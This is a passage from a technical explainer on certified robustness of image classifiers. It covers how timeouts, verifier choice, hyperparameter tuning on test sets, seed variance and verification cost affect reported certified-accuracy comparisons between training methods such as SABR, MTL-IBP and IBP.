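Each extension of the cutoff also wastes more time on the images that still time out. Suppose every tenfold increase in the cutoff settles half of the images still undecided. For the wide network at 2/255, raising the cutoff from 1,000 to 10,000 seconds would settle about 716 images and leave 717. Those 717 would run for another 9,000 seconds each, or about 1,790 hours in total, before timing out again. A further increase to 100,000 seconds would settle only about 359 more images, half as many, and the 358 left over would run for some 8,950 more hours, five times as long. Few groups would take the second step, so some of the range will usually remain.

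### One number for several kinds of failure

Certified accuracy counts an image as a success or a failure, but an image can fail for several reasons. The network may misclassify the unchanged image, which the standard accuracy already reveals. If it classifies the image correctly, there are three possibilities: someone found a counterexample, time ran out, or the program stopped with an error. The figures for the six networks are enough to separate most of these, again assuming that there were no crashes:

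| Dataset and radius | Network | Misclassified | Counterexample | Timeout | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 1,646 | 1,092 | 658 | 6,604 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 1,463 | 1,076 | 1,433 | 6,028 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 4,281 | 2,036 | 134 | 3,549 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 4,226 | 2,182 | 132 | 3,460 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 5,879 | 1,104 | 236 | 2,781 |
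| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 5,811 | 953 | 401 | 2,835 |

The wide network has lower certified accuracy than the standard one at both CIFAR-10 radii, but for different reasons. At 2/255, it classifies 183 more images correctly and has 16 fewer counterexamples, but it also has 775 more timeouts, so its lower score is evidence only that it is harder for α,β-CROWN to verify. At 8/255, the two networks have almost the same number of timeouts and the wide one has 146 more counterexamples, which is evidence that it is less robust.

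A counterexample is a permanent result, because no better verifier can certify that image for the same network. This is true only if the counterexample's input is strictly within the stated limits. Earlier competitions let counterexamples exceed the limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove an image robust while another received credit for a counterexample just outside them. Since 2026, the organisers have accepted only counterexamples that satisfy the limits exactly.

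The network's output is harder to judge because computers round their results. A margin very close to zero can be positive on one machine and negative on another. If a counterexample satisfies the output conditions only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the organisers give the tool full points but do not treat the result as proof that another tool was wrong. Someone evaluating a certified network could also put such images in a separate group.

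A timeout depends on the network, the verifier, the settings and the hardware. It means that this search was too slow, and a better splitting rule or a faster GPU may change the outcome. We may learn nothing about the network from a crash. If the GPU ran out of memory, the fix is to run the image again with a smaller batch, which may take only a few seconds.

A single score can also hide a software error. Agate, an early-stage verifier in the competition, had a bug in the code that processes counterexamples before saving them. On a benchmark for text classifiers, the organisers marked 661 of its answers as incorrect, while the best tools found valid counterexamples to 662 properties. Agate had probably recognised nearly all of those properties as false and then saved the wrong inputs. A certified-accuracy score would not reveal this bug, because an image counts as not robust whether its counterexample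 is valid, invalid or missing. If a tool with the same bug reported false counterexamples on robust images, the score would fall and the error would still go unnoticed.

The competition rules give no points for a timeout, an error or an answer of "unknown". That makes sense for ranking tools, since none of the three is a correct answer. But someone judging a network needs to take a different next step for each.

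### Does the score measure the network or the verifier?

The main argument for counting timeouts as failures is that an input has no guarantee until someone proves it. A system that may act only on certified inputs cannot act on an image that is probably robust but has no proof. The competition report makes a similar point in its description of the six networks, that better training is of limited practical value if nobody can establish the guarantees within a reasonable budget. On this view, certified training is partly meant to make networks easy to verify, so a network that causes many timeouts deserves a lower score.

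When timeouts count as failures, nobody can raise a score by doing less verification. The obvious alternatives are worse. Leaving undecided images out of the calculation would give the wide network at 2/255 a score of 6,028 out of 8,567, or 70.4%. This is not a lower limit, since the true figure could be as low as 60.28%. Counting undecided images as robust would give 74.61%, and the score would go up whenever the verifier found fewer counterexamples. With no verifier at all, the network would get its full adversarial accuracy.

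Critics of the rule object that a research group with more hardware can report a better score for an identical network. The effect also varies by network. In the figures above, counting timeouts as failures could understate true robust accuracy by up to 14.33 points for one network and 1.32 for another.

Gowal and colleagues used a complete solver partly to avoid this problem. Earlier work had found that a network trained with one verification method's bounds was often easy to verify only with that method, so comparing networks with any one fast method would have been unfair. Complete solvers that finish on every image all give the same result. With 3 timeouts in 10,000, the score depends almost entirely on the network, but with 1,433 it also depends on the choice of verifier.

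Gowal and colleagues' results for ImageNet64 are an extreme case. At a radius of 1/255, a network trained with IBP had a verified error of 93.87% and a PGD error of 90.88%, so its true robust accuracy was between 6.13% and 9.12%. A complete solver was too slow here, so they used only IBP bounds, which proved nothing useful about an adversarially trained network with a PGD error of 70.03%. Its true robust accuracy could have been anywhere from 0% to 29.97%. They put a dash in the table instead of 100% error, and recommended using the PGD error as a lower limit on the error in such cases. Replacing the dash with a certified accuracy of zero would give a valid lower limit on robust accuracy, but a reader could easily mistake it for a finding that the network is fragile.

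Counting timeouts as failures makes sense for someone who needs certificates, but the complaint against it is convincing for someone who wants to know which training method produces more robust networks. The same evaluation can serve both if it includes the number of undecided images. Certified accuracy should remain the headline figure because it is the only one backed by proofs. But a higher certified accuracy shows that one network is more robust than another on the test set only if their ranges do not overlap, and they overlap in all three pairs above.

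Kaulen and colleagues go further and argue that research should aim for networks that can be verified quickly, instead of using ever longer cutoffs to certify a few more images. Success would also largely settle the dispute, because a network's certified accuracy is nearly equal to its true robust accuracy when there are almost no timeouts. It would not help with existing networks, though, and networks that are easier to verify may have lower standard accuracy.

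### What to report

A certified accuracy needs only a few extra figures to become interpretable. The evaluation already produces all of them, so they take no additional computing time:

| Item | What to give |
|---|---|
| Test set | Dataset, radius, number of images and how they were chosen |
| Misclassified | Number of unchanged images that the network gets wrong |
| Attacked | Number of correctly classified images with a checked counterexample, and the attack used |
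| Certified | Number of correctly classified images with a proof |
| Undecided | Number of timeouts and, separately, number of crashes and other errors |
| Verifier | Name, version, changed settings, batch size and numerical precision |
| Cutoff | Seconds per image, and whether they include loading, the attack and the fast bounds |
| Hardware | GPU, processor cores, memory and number of searches sharing the GPU |

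The numbers of misclassified, attacked, certified and undecided images must add up to the size of the test set. If they don't, the evaluation has lost some images or counted some twice. For the wide network at 2/255, the result could be reported as "10,000 images: 1,463 misclassified, 1,076 attacked, 6,028 certified, 1,433 undecided after 1,000 seconds; true robust accuracy between 60.28% and 74.61%."

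Whether the time limit includes loading matters mainly when the limit is short. In the competition, α,β-CROWN had an overhead of 5.6 seconds even on trivial networks. That is negligible with a limit of 1,000 seconds but more than a quarter of a 20-second limit, so the organisers adjust the time limits for overhead.

Publishing the outcome and running time for each image, along with the counterexamples, also helps, because someone with a better verifier can then work on the 1,433 undecided images without repeating the other 8,567. The counterexamples are easy to check independently, but the proofs usually are not. Ladner and colleagues say a longer-term goal for the competition is to require verifiers to produce proofs that others can check. Until that is common, a reader who doubts that an image was correctly certified has to trust the verifier or run another one on it.

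## Comparing certified accuracies from different papers

In results published by 2022 for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SABR's certified accuracy was 62.84% and CROWN-IBP's was 53.97%, a difference of 8.87 points. The networks were different, but so were the verifiers. SABR's figure came from MN-BaB, while CROWN-IBP's came from much looser interval bounds. Certified accuracy depends on the network, the verifier, the cutoff and the machine, so a change in any of them can look like progress in training.

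Running the new verifier on the old network splits such a lead into two parts:

published lead = (new network − old network, both with the new verifier) + (new verifier − old verifier, both on the old network)

Only the first part is evidence for the new training method.

### Verifying the older networks again

Müller and colleagues ran this control experiment for SABR. They used MN-BaB both to verify the CIFAR-10 networks that other groups had released and to compute the adversarial accuracies. The table compares their results with the previously published certified accuracies.

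| Radius | Training method | Published certified accuracy (%) | Certified by MN-BaB (%) | Adversarial accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | COLT | 60.5 | 61.02 | 66.17 |
| 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 53.97 | 58.19 | 59.58 |
| 2/255 | SABR | 62.84 | 62.57 | 65.76 |
| 8/255 | COLT | 27.5 | 27.60 | 31.81 |
| 8/255 | CROWN-IBP | 33.38 | 33.18 | 33.33 |
| 8/255 | IBP | 34.97 | 35.30 | 35.43 |
| 8/255 | SABR | 35.13 | 35.25 | 35.70 |

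Most certified accuracies barely changed when the networks were re-verified with MN-BaB. COLT's networks had already been verified with a mixed-integer solver, so MN-BaB raised their scores only slightly. But CROWN-IBP's score at 2/255 rose by 4.22 points, which cut SABR's lead over it to 4.38 points. About half of the published lead therefore came from the difference in verifiers.

The adversarial accuracies support firmer conclusions than the certified ones do. At 2/255, the CROWN-IBP network's adversarial accuracy is 59.58%, so no verifier can certify more than that. SABR's network has a certified accuracy of 62.57%, so it is robust on at least 299 more of the 10,000 test images. By the same argument, SABR's network is also more robust than COLT's and CROWN-IBP's at 8/255.

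At 2/255, the true robust accuracy of COLT's network lies between 61.02% and 66.17%, a range that contains SABR's entire range. COLT's network could therefore be more robust than SABR's, even though SABR has the higher certified accuracy.

At 8/255 the older IBP network has five more certified images than SABR's. SABR's advantage there is standard accuracy, at 52.00% compared with 48.94%.

The experiment does not include an IBP network for 2/255, the radius at which SABR's published lead over IBP was almost 10 points, because nobody had released one. IBP-R is also missing because neither its code nor its networks were public, but its published 61.97% came from β-CROWN, and a better verifier would probably not have changed it much. The released CROWN-IBP network did not match its published standard accuracy, although Müller and colleagues tried both the best and the last saved version and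 used the better one. Part of the 4.22-point rise may therefore come from different weights. The small fall at 8/255 must come at least in part from different weights, since the published 33.38% is higher than the released network's adversarial accuracy.

Evaluating every network with the same verifier also doesn't show why one network is better than another. SABR's training differed from that of the older methods in more than its loss. At 2/255, for example, it multiplied the outputs of unstable ReLUs by 0.8 when propagating its boxes. A longer search for good training settings could also put one method ahead, and only retraining the older methods can test that.

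### Training every method under one protocol

In CTBENCH, Mao and colleagues put eight training methods into one code library, tuned each method's settings and verified all the certified-training networks in the same way. They also corrected how existing code handled batch normalisation. Some programs changed the layer statistics several times per weight update, so the attack and the ordinary loss were computed on slightly different networks.

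Almost every method improved, but IBP improved more than the methods that had been reported to outperform it. The table shows how far the two mixed losses lead IBP in certified accuracy, first in the original publications and then under the common protocol.

| Dataset and radius | SABR, published (points) | SABR, common protocol (points) | MTL-IBP, published (points) | MTL-IBP, common protocol (points) |
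|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.30 | −0.12 | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 9.99 | 7.62 | 10.39 | 8.42 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 2.59 | 1.14 | 8.22 | 7.91 |

All ten leads shrank, but the large ones survived. One reversed on TinyImageNet, where CROWN-IBP rose from 17.93% to 22.14% and overtook SABR, which had led by 2.53 points in the published figures. At the larger radii, the claimed gains in certified accuracy almost disappeared. At 2/255, the new IBP network also provides the comparison missing from SABR's control experiment. Its adversarial accuracy is 56.10%, well below SABR's certified accuracy of 63.61%.

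For one result, the improvement can be roughly divided between the new library and further tuning. The published IBP network for MNIST at 0.3 has a certified accuracy of 93.10%. The same settings gave 93.18% in the new library, and further tuning gave 93.80%, so most of the gain came from the tuning. Mao and colleagues warn that the two effects can't be cleanly separated, because their code changes also made new settings possible.

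The choice of library mattered much more on a smaller, five-layer network. With settings carried over from CNN-7, the library of De Palma and colleagues produced certified accuracies of 81.81% for IBP and 91.45% for MTL-IBP. The new library produced 92.88% and 92.49%. The mixed loss therefore appears to add almost ten points in the first library's results but nothing in the second's.

### How the search for settings changes the ranking

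Even under a common protocol, results depend on which settings the search covers. For SABR, Mao and colleagues mostly kept the published size of the small box and tried larger ones when many images lacked proofs. Kaulen and colleagues ran an optimiser for 300 trials per method and benchmark, varying all the settings together and including much smaller boxes. On TinyImageNet, they found a SABR network with 40.61% standard and 28.86% certified accuracy, compared with 30.58% and 20.96% in the earlier comparison. MTL-IBP's lead over SABR in certified accuracy fell from 6.77 to 1.81 percentage points.

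SABR's lead over CROWN-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 has changed with every comparison:

| Comparison | SABR standard (%) | SABR certified (%) | CROWN-IBP standard (%) | CROWN-IBP certified (%) | Certified lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published figures | 79.24 | 62.84 | 71.52 | 53.97 | 8.87 |
| Released networks, one verifier | 79.52 | 62.57 | 71.27 | 58.19 | 4.38 |
| Mao and colleagues | 77.86 | 63.61 | 67.60 | 57.11 | 6.50 |
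| Kaulen and colleagues | 80.15 | 64.44 | 76.33 | 60.94 | 3.50 |

SABR is ahead in all four, which is good evidence that it does better but doesn't establish by how much. The last two rows even use different versions of CROWN-IBP. Mao and colleagues used loss fusion, a shortcut that bounds the training loss directly instead of each margin, which saves computation when there are many classes. Kaulen and colleagues left it out on CIFAR-10 because they got better results without it.

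The goal of the search also affects the reported accuracies. Mao and colleagues tuned for certified accuracy alone, De Palma and colleagues tuned for the sum of standard and certified accuracy, and most other groups have not published their criterion. Different criteria lead to different trade-offs between the two accuracies. The MTL-IBP network in the common protocol has 1.17 points more certified accuracy than the published one but 1.29 points less standard accuracy, so neither is better on both. Kaulen and colleagues therefore compare whole Pareto fronts. At 8/255, all four of their methods contribute to the combined front, and the networks with the highest standard accuracy on it come from IBP and CROWN-IBP.

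Two published scores may be measured on different inputs. Müller and colleagues cropped the TinyImageNet images to 56 by 56 pixels for both training and evaluation, while the two later comparisons kept them at 64 by 64. The crop removes almost a quarter of each picture, and with it the same share of the input values an attacker could change.

The size of a reported gain also depends on which methods are compared. SortNet is an architecture that limits how much its outputs can change when the input changes. In a comparison by Müller and colleagues, it reaches 54.84% standard and 40.39% certified accuracy at 8/255, while SABR reaches 52.38% and 35.13%. SABR is clearly better at 2/255. A paper that claims the best result at 8/255 but compares only IBP-based training methods therefore leaves out a stronger competitor.

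### Tuning on the test set

Researchers try many settings and keep the best. If they choose by accuracy on the test images, part of the best setting's score comes from luck with those particular images and will not carry over to new ones. The usual remedy is to set aside some training images as a validation set, choose the settings on those, and use the test set only once, at the end.

Kaulen and colleagues say that tuning on the test set seems common in certified training, and they did the same in their main experiments so that their figures would be comparable with earlier ones. They then repeated the tuning on CIFAR-10 with a random 20% of the training images as a validation set, and verified the resulting networks on the test set with the same 1,000-second cutoff.

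At 2/255, tuning on the test set produced a better Pareto front than tuning on the validation set for every method, and at 8/255 it almost always did. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated how well these networks generalise.

The direction of this result is convincing, but the size of the effect is harder to judge. The validation set takes 10,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Unless the final networks were retrained on all 50,000, they had less training data, which would lower their accuracy even without any bias from tuning. A cleaner test would train on the same 40,000 images in both cases and change only the set used to choose the settings.

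Luck alone can matter at this scale. Suppose 300 settings are equally good and their test scores differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The highest score will then be almost 0.9 points above the true level on average. Real settings are not equally good, so the bias is usually smaller, but 0.9 points is larger than most differences between recent methods at 8/255.

When every method is tuned on the test set, part of the resulting bias cancels in the comparison, but some may remain. In the search by Kaulen and colleagues, SABR and MTL-IBP each had four adjustable settings of their own and IBP had two, so the newer methods had more opportunities to fit the test images.

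If a verifier has certified 6,400 test images, the network is robust on those images no matter how its settings were chosen. The bias affects only the estimate of what share of new images the verifier would certify.

### Noise from the test images

Even without tuning, a score on a limited number of images is only an estimate of the score on new images of the same kind. For a certified accuracy p measured on n randomly chosen images, the standard error is

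√(p(1 − p)/n)

The error in a comparison is smaller when both networks face the same images, because networks tend to fail on the same ones. If d is the share of images that exactly one of the two networks has certified, the standard error of a small difference is about

√(d/n)

The CTBENCH results make it possible to estimate d. Mao and colleagues counted how many of six certified-training networks succeeded on each CIFAR-10 image at 2/255. All six had proofs for 4,311 images and none had a proof for 2,350, far more in both groups than chance would produce. From the full counts, two of the six networks disagree on about 1,509 of the 10,000 images on average, so d is about 0.15. This gives the following 95% margins of error for a certified accuracy near 63%:

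| Test images | One score (points) | Difference between two networks on the same images (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.5 | ±7.6 |
| 500 | ±4.2 | ±3.4 |
| 1,000 | ±3.0 | ±2.4 |
| 10,000 | ±0.9 | ±0.8 |

Researchers often verify only a subset of the test images to save time. Müller and colleagues tested variants of SABR on the first 1,000 test images. Placing the small box around the original image instead of near the attack's result lowered certified accuracy from 61.0% to 27.4%, too large a drop for sampling error to explain. Letting the small box extend outside the allowed region raised accuracy from 61.0% to 61.9%, a gain of nine images. This is well within the margin of 2.4 points, so the experiment does not show that this variant is better.

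### Noise from the training seed

Training starts from random weights and processes the images in random order. A number called the seed determines both, so a different seed produces a different network. Mao and colleagues trained each method with three seeds. Their main results for CIFAR-10, which come from one fixed seed, appear below beside the averages and standard deviations across the three seeds.

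| Training method | Main result at 2/255 (%) | Three seeds at 2/255 (%) | Main result at 8/255 (%) | Three seeds at 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 55.99 | 55.32 ± 0.68 | 35.28 | 34.99 ± 0.28 |
| CROWN-IBP | 57.11 | 56.69 ± 0.58 | 32.59 | 32.49 ± 0.18 |
| SABR | 63.61 | 63.62 ± 0.22 | 35.34 | 34.97 ± 0.62 |
| MTL-IBP | 64.41 | 64.00 ± 0.37 | 35.41 | 35.23 ± 0.18 |

The eight-point lead of the mixed losses over IBP at 2/255 is many times larger than this noise. MTL-IBP's lead over SABR is 0.80 points in the main results but only 0.38 in the averages, with a standard error of about 0.25, so three seeds are too few to establish it. At 8/255, SABR and IBP are level.

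According to Mao and colleagues, earlier publications trained with three seeds and reported only the best result. For normally distributed scores, the best of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. With the spreads in the table, that would add 0.58 points to IBP at 2/255 but only 0.19 to SABR, so reporting only the best result can distort comparisons between methods as well as inflate their scores.

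Kaulen and colleagues treat a difference from earlier results as significant only if it exceeds 0.5 points, the largest standard deviation they saw across three seeds. This rule is too lenient for the noisiest methods. Single runs of two equally good methods will differ by more than 0.5 points about half the time if each method has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and about 8% of the time if each has a standard deviation of 0.2 points. Fixing the seed does not remove the problem, because GPU calculations can vary between runs and produce noticeably different networks.

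Le and Cao (2026) found far larger seed effects in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*. They trained ten small residual networks on MNIST that differed only in their seeds, and ten more to detect frost in images of the surface of Mars. They then gave α,β-CROWN five minutes for each of 100 test images per network and radius.

The MNIST networks had almost identical standard accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.057 points. At a radius of 0.007, their certified accuracy averaged 54.3% with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. On the Mars images, the largest standard deviation was 11.8 points. Le and Cao compare these figures with gains of 2.04 to 9.85 points claimed in eleven publications on certified robustness. None of the publications gave confidence intervals, and Le and Cao argue that the claims are unconvincing.

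That conclusion is too strong for the methods discussed here. These networks had ordinary training, with no attack or bound in the loss, whereas Mao and colleagues found standard deviations below 0.7 points for certified training on CIFAR-10. The radius also magnifies the effect. Average certified accuracy on MNIST fell from 81.6% at radius 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, so a small difference in the radius at which a network's proofs begin to fail can move most of its images from certified to undecided or refuted. Error bars for SABR or MTL-IBP have to come from networks trained with those methods.

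Using only 100 images also adds noise. If the networks succeed or fail independently on each image, equally robust networks can have scores with a standard deviation of up to 5 points. The observed standard deviation for the Mars images was between 4.9 and 6.3 points at five of the six radii. Le and Cao also split the images into two halves and checked whether the same networks did well on both. On MNIST the correlation between halves was at least 0.966, so the networks do differ in robustness. On the Mars images it was as low as 0.311, as one would expect if much of the spread came from the small sample.

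The study does show that similar standard accuracy is a poor guide to how many proofs a verifier will find on ordinary networks. This gives someone deploying a network a reason to verify that network rather than another trained from the same code. They can legitimately pick the best of ten seeds if they then confirm its score on fresh images, but that score is not legitimate evidence that the training method is better.

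### How far to trust the verifier

A bug that makes a verifier report a false proof raises certified accuracy, and readers can't detect it from the score. Such bugs are unlikely in IBP because it needs only one formula for linear layers and one for ReLUs, and a careful reader can check the whole program. A complete verifier also has to choose splits, adjust thousands of multipliers, process cases in batches and track which cases remain open. If it loses one case, it may report a proof without having checked that part of the box.

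Competition results suggest that such errors are rare in the best tool. In 2026, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 problems and gave one incorrect or unsupported answer. At that rate, a network with 6,600 certified images would have about two wrong answers, far fewer than the variation between seeds. But the count of wrong answers includes invalid counterexamples, which lower certified accuracy, and it can omit false proofs, because the organisers notice a false proof only if they know of a counterexample. The stricter rule for counterexamples at least prevents a point just outside the box from making a correct proof look false.

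Problems with known answers test a verifier more directly. The two-ReLU network from the earlier sections can supply them. With a constant of 1.999 instead of 2.5, its smallest margin is −0.001, so any proof of robustness is false. With 2.001, the smallest margin is 0.001, so any counterexample is false. Useful tests need much larger networks but work the same way. Problems with hidden counterexamples matter most for certified accuracy because they expose false proofs. Problems known to be robust expose false counterexamples and show how many true proofs the verifier misses.

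Rounding is a separate source of error that also affects IBP. The usual single-precision format keeps about seven significant digits, so adding 0.00000001 to 1 gives exactly 1. Computing a bound involves many such additions, so if the computed lower bound is 0.0000002, the exact one may be slightly negative. A verifier can rule this out by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, but this takes extra computation and makes the bounds slightly looser. Even then, the proof may apply to an idealised network with exact arithmetic, while the deployed network rounds its results.

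Le and Cao review the evidence on how much this matters. In a 2025 benchmark by Manino and colleagues that targets floating-point errors, 3% of the verifiers' answers were wrong. The organisers of the 2025 competition found that the same verification could give different results on different hardware. In 2021, Jia and Rinard showed how to find counterexamples to false robustness claims and how to construct a network that exploits the weaknesses of incomplete verifiers.

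These cases were designed to trigger errors, so 3% is not an estimate for an ordinary CNN-7. A network that a research group trained for accuracy would trigger such errors only by accident, and mostly where a margin is very close to zero. The risk is greater when whoever supplies the network also benefits from the certificate.

A simple precaution against small rounding errors is to subtract 0.0001 from every margin before verification, so that the verifier has to prove that the true margins exceed 0.0001. Checking the bounds in an old log is less informative, because branch and bound stops as soon as a bound is positive, and the final bound is often just above zero even when the true margin is large.

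Attacking the certified images is another useful check, since a valid counterexample shows that the proof is wrong. Running a second verifier also helps. When Mao and colleagues compared MN-BaB with OVAL, the two gave different results for only 15 images at 2/255 and 9 at 8/255, so a bug in just one of the programs is less likely to have had a large effect. But both tools rest on the same principles, so they could share a mistake.

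### Checklist for a claimed improvement

1. **Verification:** Check that both scores come from the same verifier, version, cutoff and type of GPU. If they do not, compare the new network's certified accuracy with the old network's adversarial accuracy. If the first is higher on the same images, the verifier cannot explain the gain.
2. **Inputs:** Compare the radius, the image size, the normalisation and the list of test images.
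3. **Undecided images:** Add them to each certified accuracy to get the upper end of its range. Overlapping ranges leave open which network is more robust.
4. **Standard accuracy:** Look at both accuracies for both networks. If one went up and the other went down, the new method may only have chosen another point on the same trade-off.
5. **Older methods:** Find out whether the authors retrained them with the same code and a similar search. If they copied the old scores, look for higher ones in later comparisons.
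6. **Choice of settings:** Look for a validation set that is separate from the test images. Without one, expect a lower score on new images.
7. **Seeds:** Prefer averages over several seeds to the best run. For single runs on CIFAR-10, a lead of less than about one point is weak evidence.
8. **Number of images:** Compare the lead with the margin of error for that number of images. On 500 images, a lead of three points may be chance.
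9. **Competitors:** Check whether the comparison includes other kinds of robust network, especially at 8/255.
10. **Soundness:** Look for an attack on the certified images and a safety margin for rounding. If an outside party supplied the network, run a second verifier as well.

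## What the cost rules out: tuning, larger networks and inputs met in use

Complete verification of one MTL-IBP network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 takes about 131 hours on an H100. A research group can run it on a few finished networks, but not on every candidate in a search for good training settings. A deployed system cannot wait for complete verification on every new image.

### Choosing settings without the final score

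Someone who trains with MTL-IBP has to choose α, the radius of the attack, the learning rate and about ten other settings. Kaulen and colleagues tried 300 combinations for each method and benchmark. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, the search took 237 hours, including training. If the rejected networks took as long to verify as the ten that went through complete verification, verifying all 300 would take about 39,000 hours, or four and a half years on one H100. With a 100-second cutoff, it would still take more than eight months.

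The search therefore used the share of test images that IBP, CROWN-IBP or CROWN could certify in place of the final score. After each trial, the optimiser updated a statistical model that predicts standard accuracy and this share for untried settings, then picked the settings most likely to improve the Pareto front. Branch and bound ran only on networks from the finished front, and on just one from each group with nearly identical results.

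A rank correlation shows how well the stand-in orders networks. It is 1 if both scores give the same order, about 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. These are the correlations between CROWN's certified accuracy and the final one, with the number of networks in brackets:

| Training method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
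| IBP | 0.74 (11) | 1.00 (13) | 0.62 (9) |
| CROWN-IBP | 0.85 (10) | 1.00 (8) | 0.70 (5) |
| SABR | 0.67 (11) | 0.84 (12) | 0.39 (7) |
| MTL-IBP | 0.33 (10) | 0.98 (12) | 1.00 (2) |

The average correlation is 0.76, but it includes a 1 from a comparison of only two networks, where the only possible values are 1 and −1. For MTL-IBP at 8/255, the two orders differ no more than they would if three pairs of neighbours had swapped places. At 2/255, the correlation over ten networks is 0.33, which two unrelated orders would reach about one time in six.

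A low correlation can make the search discard the best network. Suppose two networks have the same standard accuracy. CROWN certifies 52% of the images for one and 50% for the other, but branch and bound would certify 63% and 65%. The search drops the second network and favours settings similar to those of the first. Nobody notices the mistake, because nobody runs branch and bound on the second network.

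The search at 2/255 also required a certified accuracy of at least 40%, which could exclude good networks if the search measured it with CROWN, the stand-in verifier. For one MTL-IBP network in CTBENCH, IBP and CROWN-IBP together certified only 23.31% of the test images, but certified accuracy reached 64.41% with branch and bound. CROWN would have had to certify almost 17 percentage points more than IBP and CROWN-IBP did for that network to qualify.

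The correlations cover only networks on the Pareto front, because the others had no final score. They therefore leave out any good networks that the search wrongly discarded. Kaulen and colleagues point instead to the quality of the networks they found, such as an MTL-IBP network with 79.87% standard and 64.54% certified accuracy, compared with 78.82% and 64.41% in CTBENCH. This is good evidence that the stand-in leads to strong networks, but it cannot show that they are the best available.

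The same problem affects their test of a simpler search, which tried 20 values of α and kept all other settings at their published values. To save computation, they compared the resulting front with their own using only CROWN. Their finding that tuning everything together can do better at 2/255 therefore depends on CROWN as a stand-in, in the setting where it is least reliable for MTL-IBP.

A short branch-and-bound run on a few images is another possible stand-in. In their study of loss values, De Palma and colleagues ran branch and bound for 15 seconds on each margin of 100 held-out images. With nine margins per image, that takes 3 hours and 45 minutes per network if done sequentially. They used the bounds to estimate the worst-case loss, which can show improvement even on images without a full proof. But 300 networks would take 1,125 hours, almost five times as long as the whole search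 with CROWN, and 100 images are too few to distinguish similar networks.

The computation verification requires also affects which networks researchers use in smaller experiments. When De Palma and colleagues compared training attacks, they raised α from 0.004 to 0.01 for MTL-IBP and from 0.01 to 0.05 for CC-IBP to make verification easier. The results may not carry over to their best networks, where the attack has more weight in the loss.

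### Why size makes verification harder

A larger network can make each case of the search slower to bound and increase the number of cases. The worst-case running time is exponential in network size, as De Palma notes. The layer sizes of CNN-7 give a more practical idea of the growth:

| Network and dataset | ReLUs | Multiplications in one pass | Margins per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7, CIFAR-10 | 229,888 | 151 million | 9 |
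| Wide CNN-7, CIFAR-10 | 459,264 | 566 million | 9 |
| CNN-7, TinyImageNet | 819,712 | 439 million | 199 |
| CNN-7, ImageNet64 | 819,712 | 440 million | 999 |

Doubling the width of the convolutional layers doubles their ReLUs but almost quadruples the multiplications, because each filter also takes twice as many inputs. If 1% of the ReLUs were unstable, the verifier could split on about 4,600 neurons instead of 2,300, and bounding each resulting case would take nearly four times as much arithmetic.

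Deeper networks take more work to verify because CROWN bounds each neuron by going back through all the earlier layers. Bounding every layer this way takes 1 + 2 + … + 7 = 28 layer steps in a seven-layer network and 45 in a nine-layer one. Errors also build up from layer to layer, so neurons in later layers get wider ranges and more of them count as unstable.

De Palma and colleagues limited this computation in OVAL. They computed ranges for all neurons with IBP, then used five steps of slope optimisation to tighten the ranges of only the unstable neurons. They did this once, before the first split, so later splits did not narrow the ranges further. They also optimised the ranges separately instead of jointly, which saves memory but loses some precision.

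Images of 64 by 64 pixels have four times as many input values as CIFAR-10 images, and CNN-7 needs about 3.6 times as many ReLUs to process them. More classes barely change the network, but they add margins to prove, and one unproven margin leaves the image undecided.

Memory can be a tighter limit than arithmetic. On an H100, Kaulen and colleagues could bound 1,024 cases at once for CNN-7 on CIFAR-10 but only 16 on TinyImageNet. The extra ReLUs alone would explain a drop to about 290, and the larger number of margins may account for much of the rest. If a batch takes equally long on both datasets, the verifier gets through 64 times fewer cases on TinyImageNet before the cutoff, which makes a full search tree six levels shallower (2^6 = 64).

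The average verification time for MTL-IBP is lower on TinyImageNet (37 seconds per test image) than on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 (47 seconds), partly because the verifier skips misclassified images. These networks classify about 40% of the TinyImageNet images correctly, compared with about 80% on CIFAR-10. Per correctly classified image, verification takes about 94 seconds on TinyImageNet and 59 on CIFAR-10.

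### What width and depth do for accuracy

In their study of IBP tightness, Mao and colleagues trained networks with 3 to 13 layers on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. They measured the share of training images that IBP could certify, as an indication of how well a network can fit the data under IBP training. This share peaked at seven layers. Tightness fell up to that depth and then rose, which suggests that deeper networks needed stronger regularisation to keep their intervals narrow. The limit on depth comes from IBP training rather than slow verification, since the experiment did not use branch and bound.

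The certified share rose steadily as width increased from half to 16 times the usual, though by less and less. Mao and colleagues explain the value of width with a linear network that compresses its input to k numbers and then reconstructs it. If the data vary in only k directions, the network can reproduce every image exactly. But for a random choice of directions and a large input, the IBP radius grows to about 2k/π times its original size, while the smallest box that contains the true outputs grows to about √(2k/π) times. With k = 100, these factors are 64 and 8. A layer as wide as the input can avoid this growth by passing each value on unchanged.

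Mao and colleagues also trained wider versions of CNN-7 and verified them with MN-BaB. These are the results at twice the usual width:

| Dataset and radius | Training method | Certified accuracy, standard width (%) | Certified accuracy, double width (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 55.85 | 56.18 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP-R | 60.87 | 62.03 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 62.84 | 63.28 |
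| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 34.17 | 33.98 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SABR | 34.12 | 34.95 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 19.46 | 19.92 |
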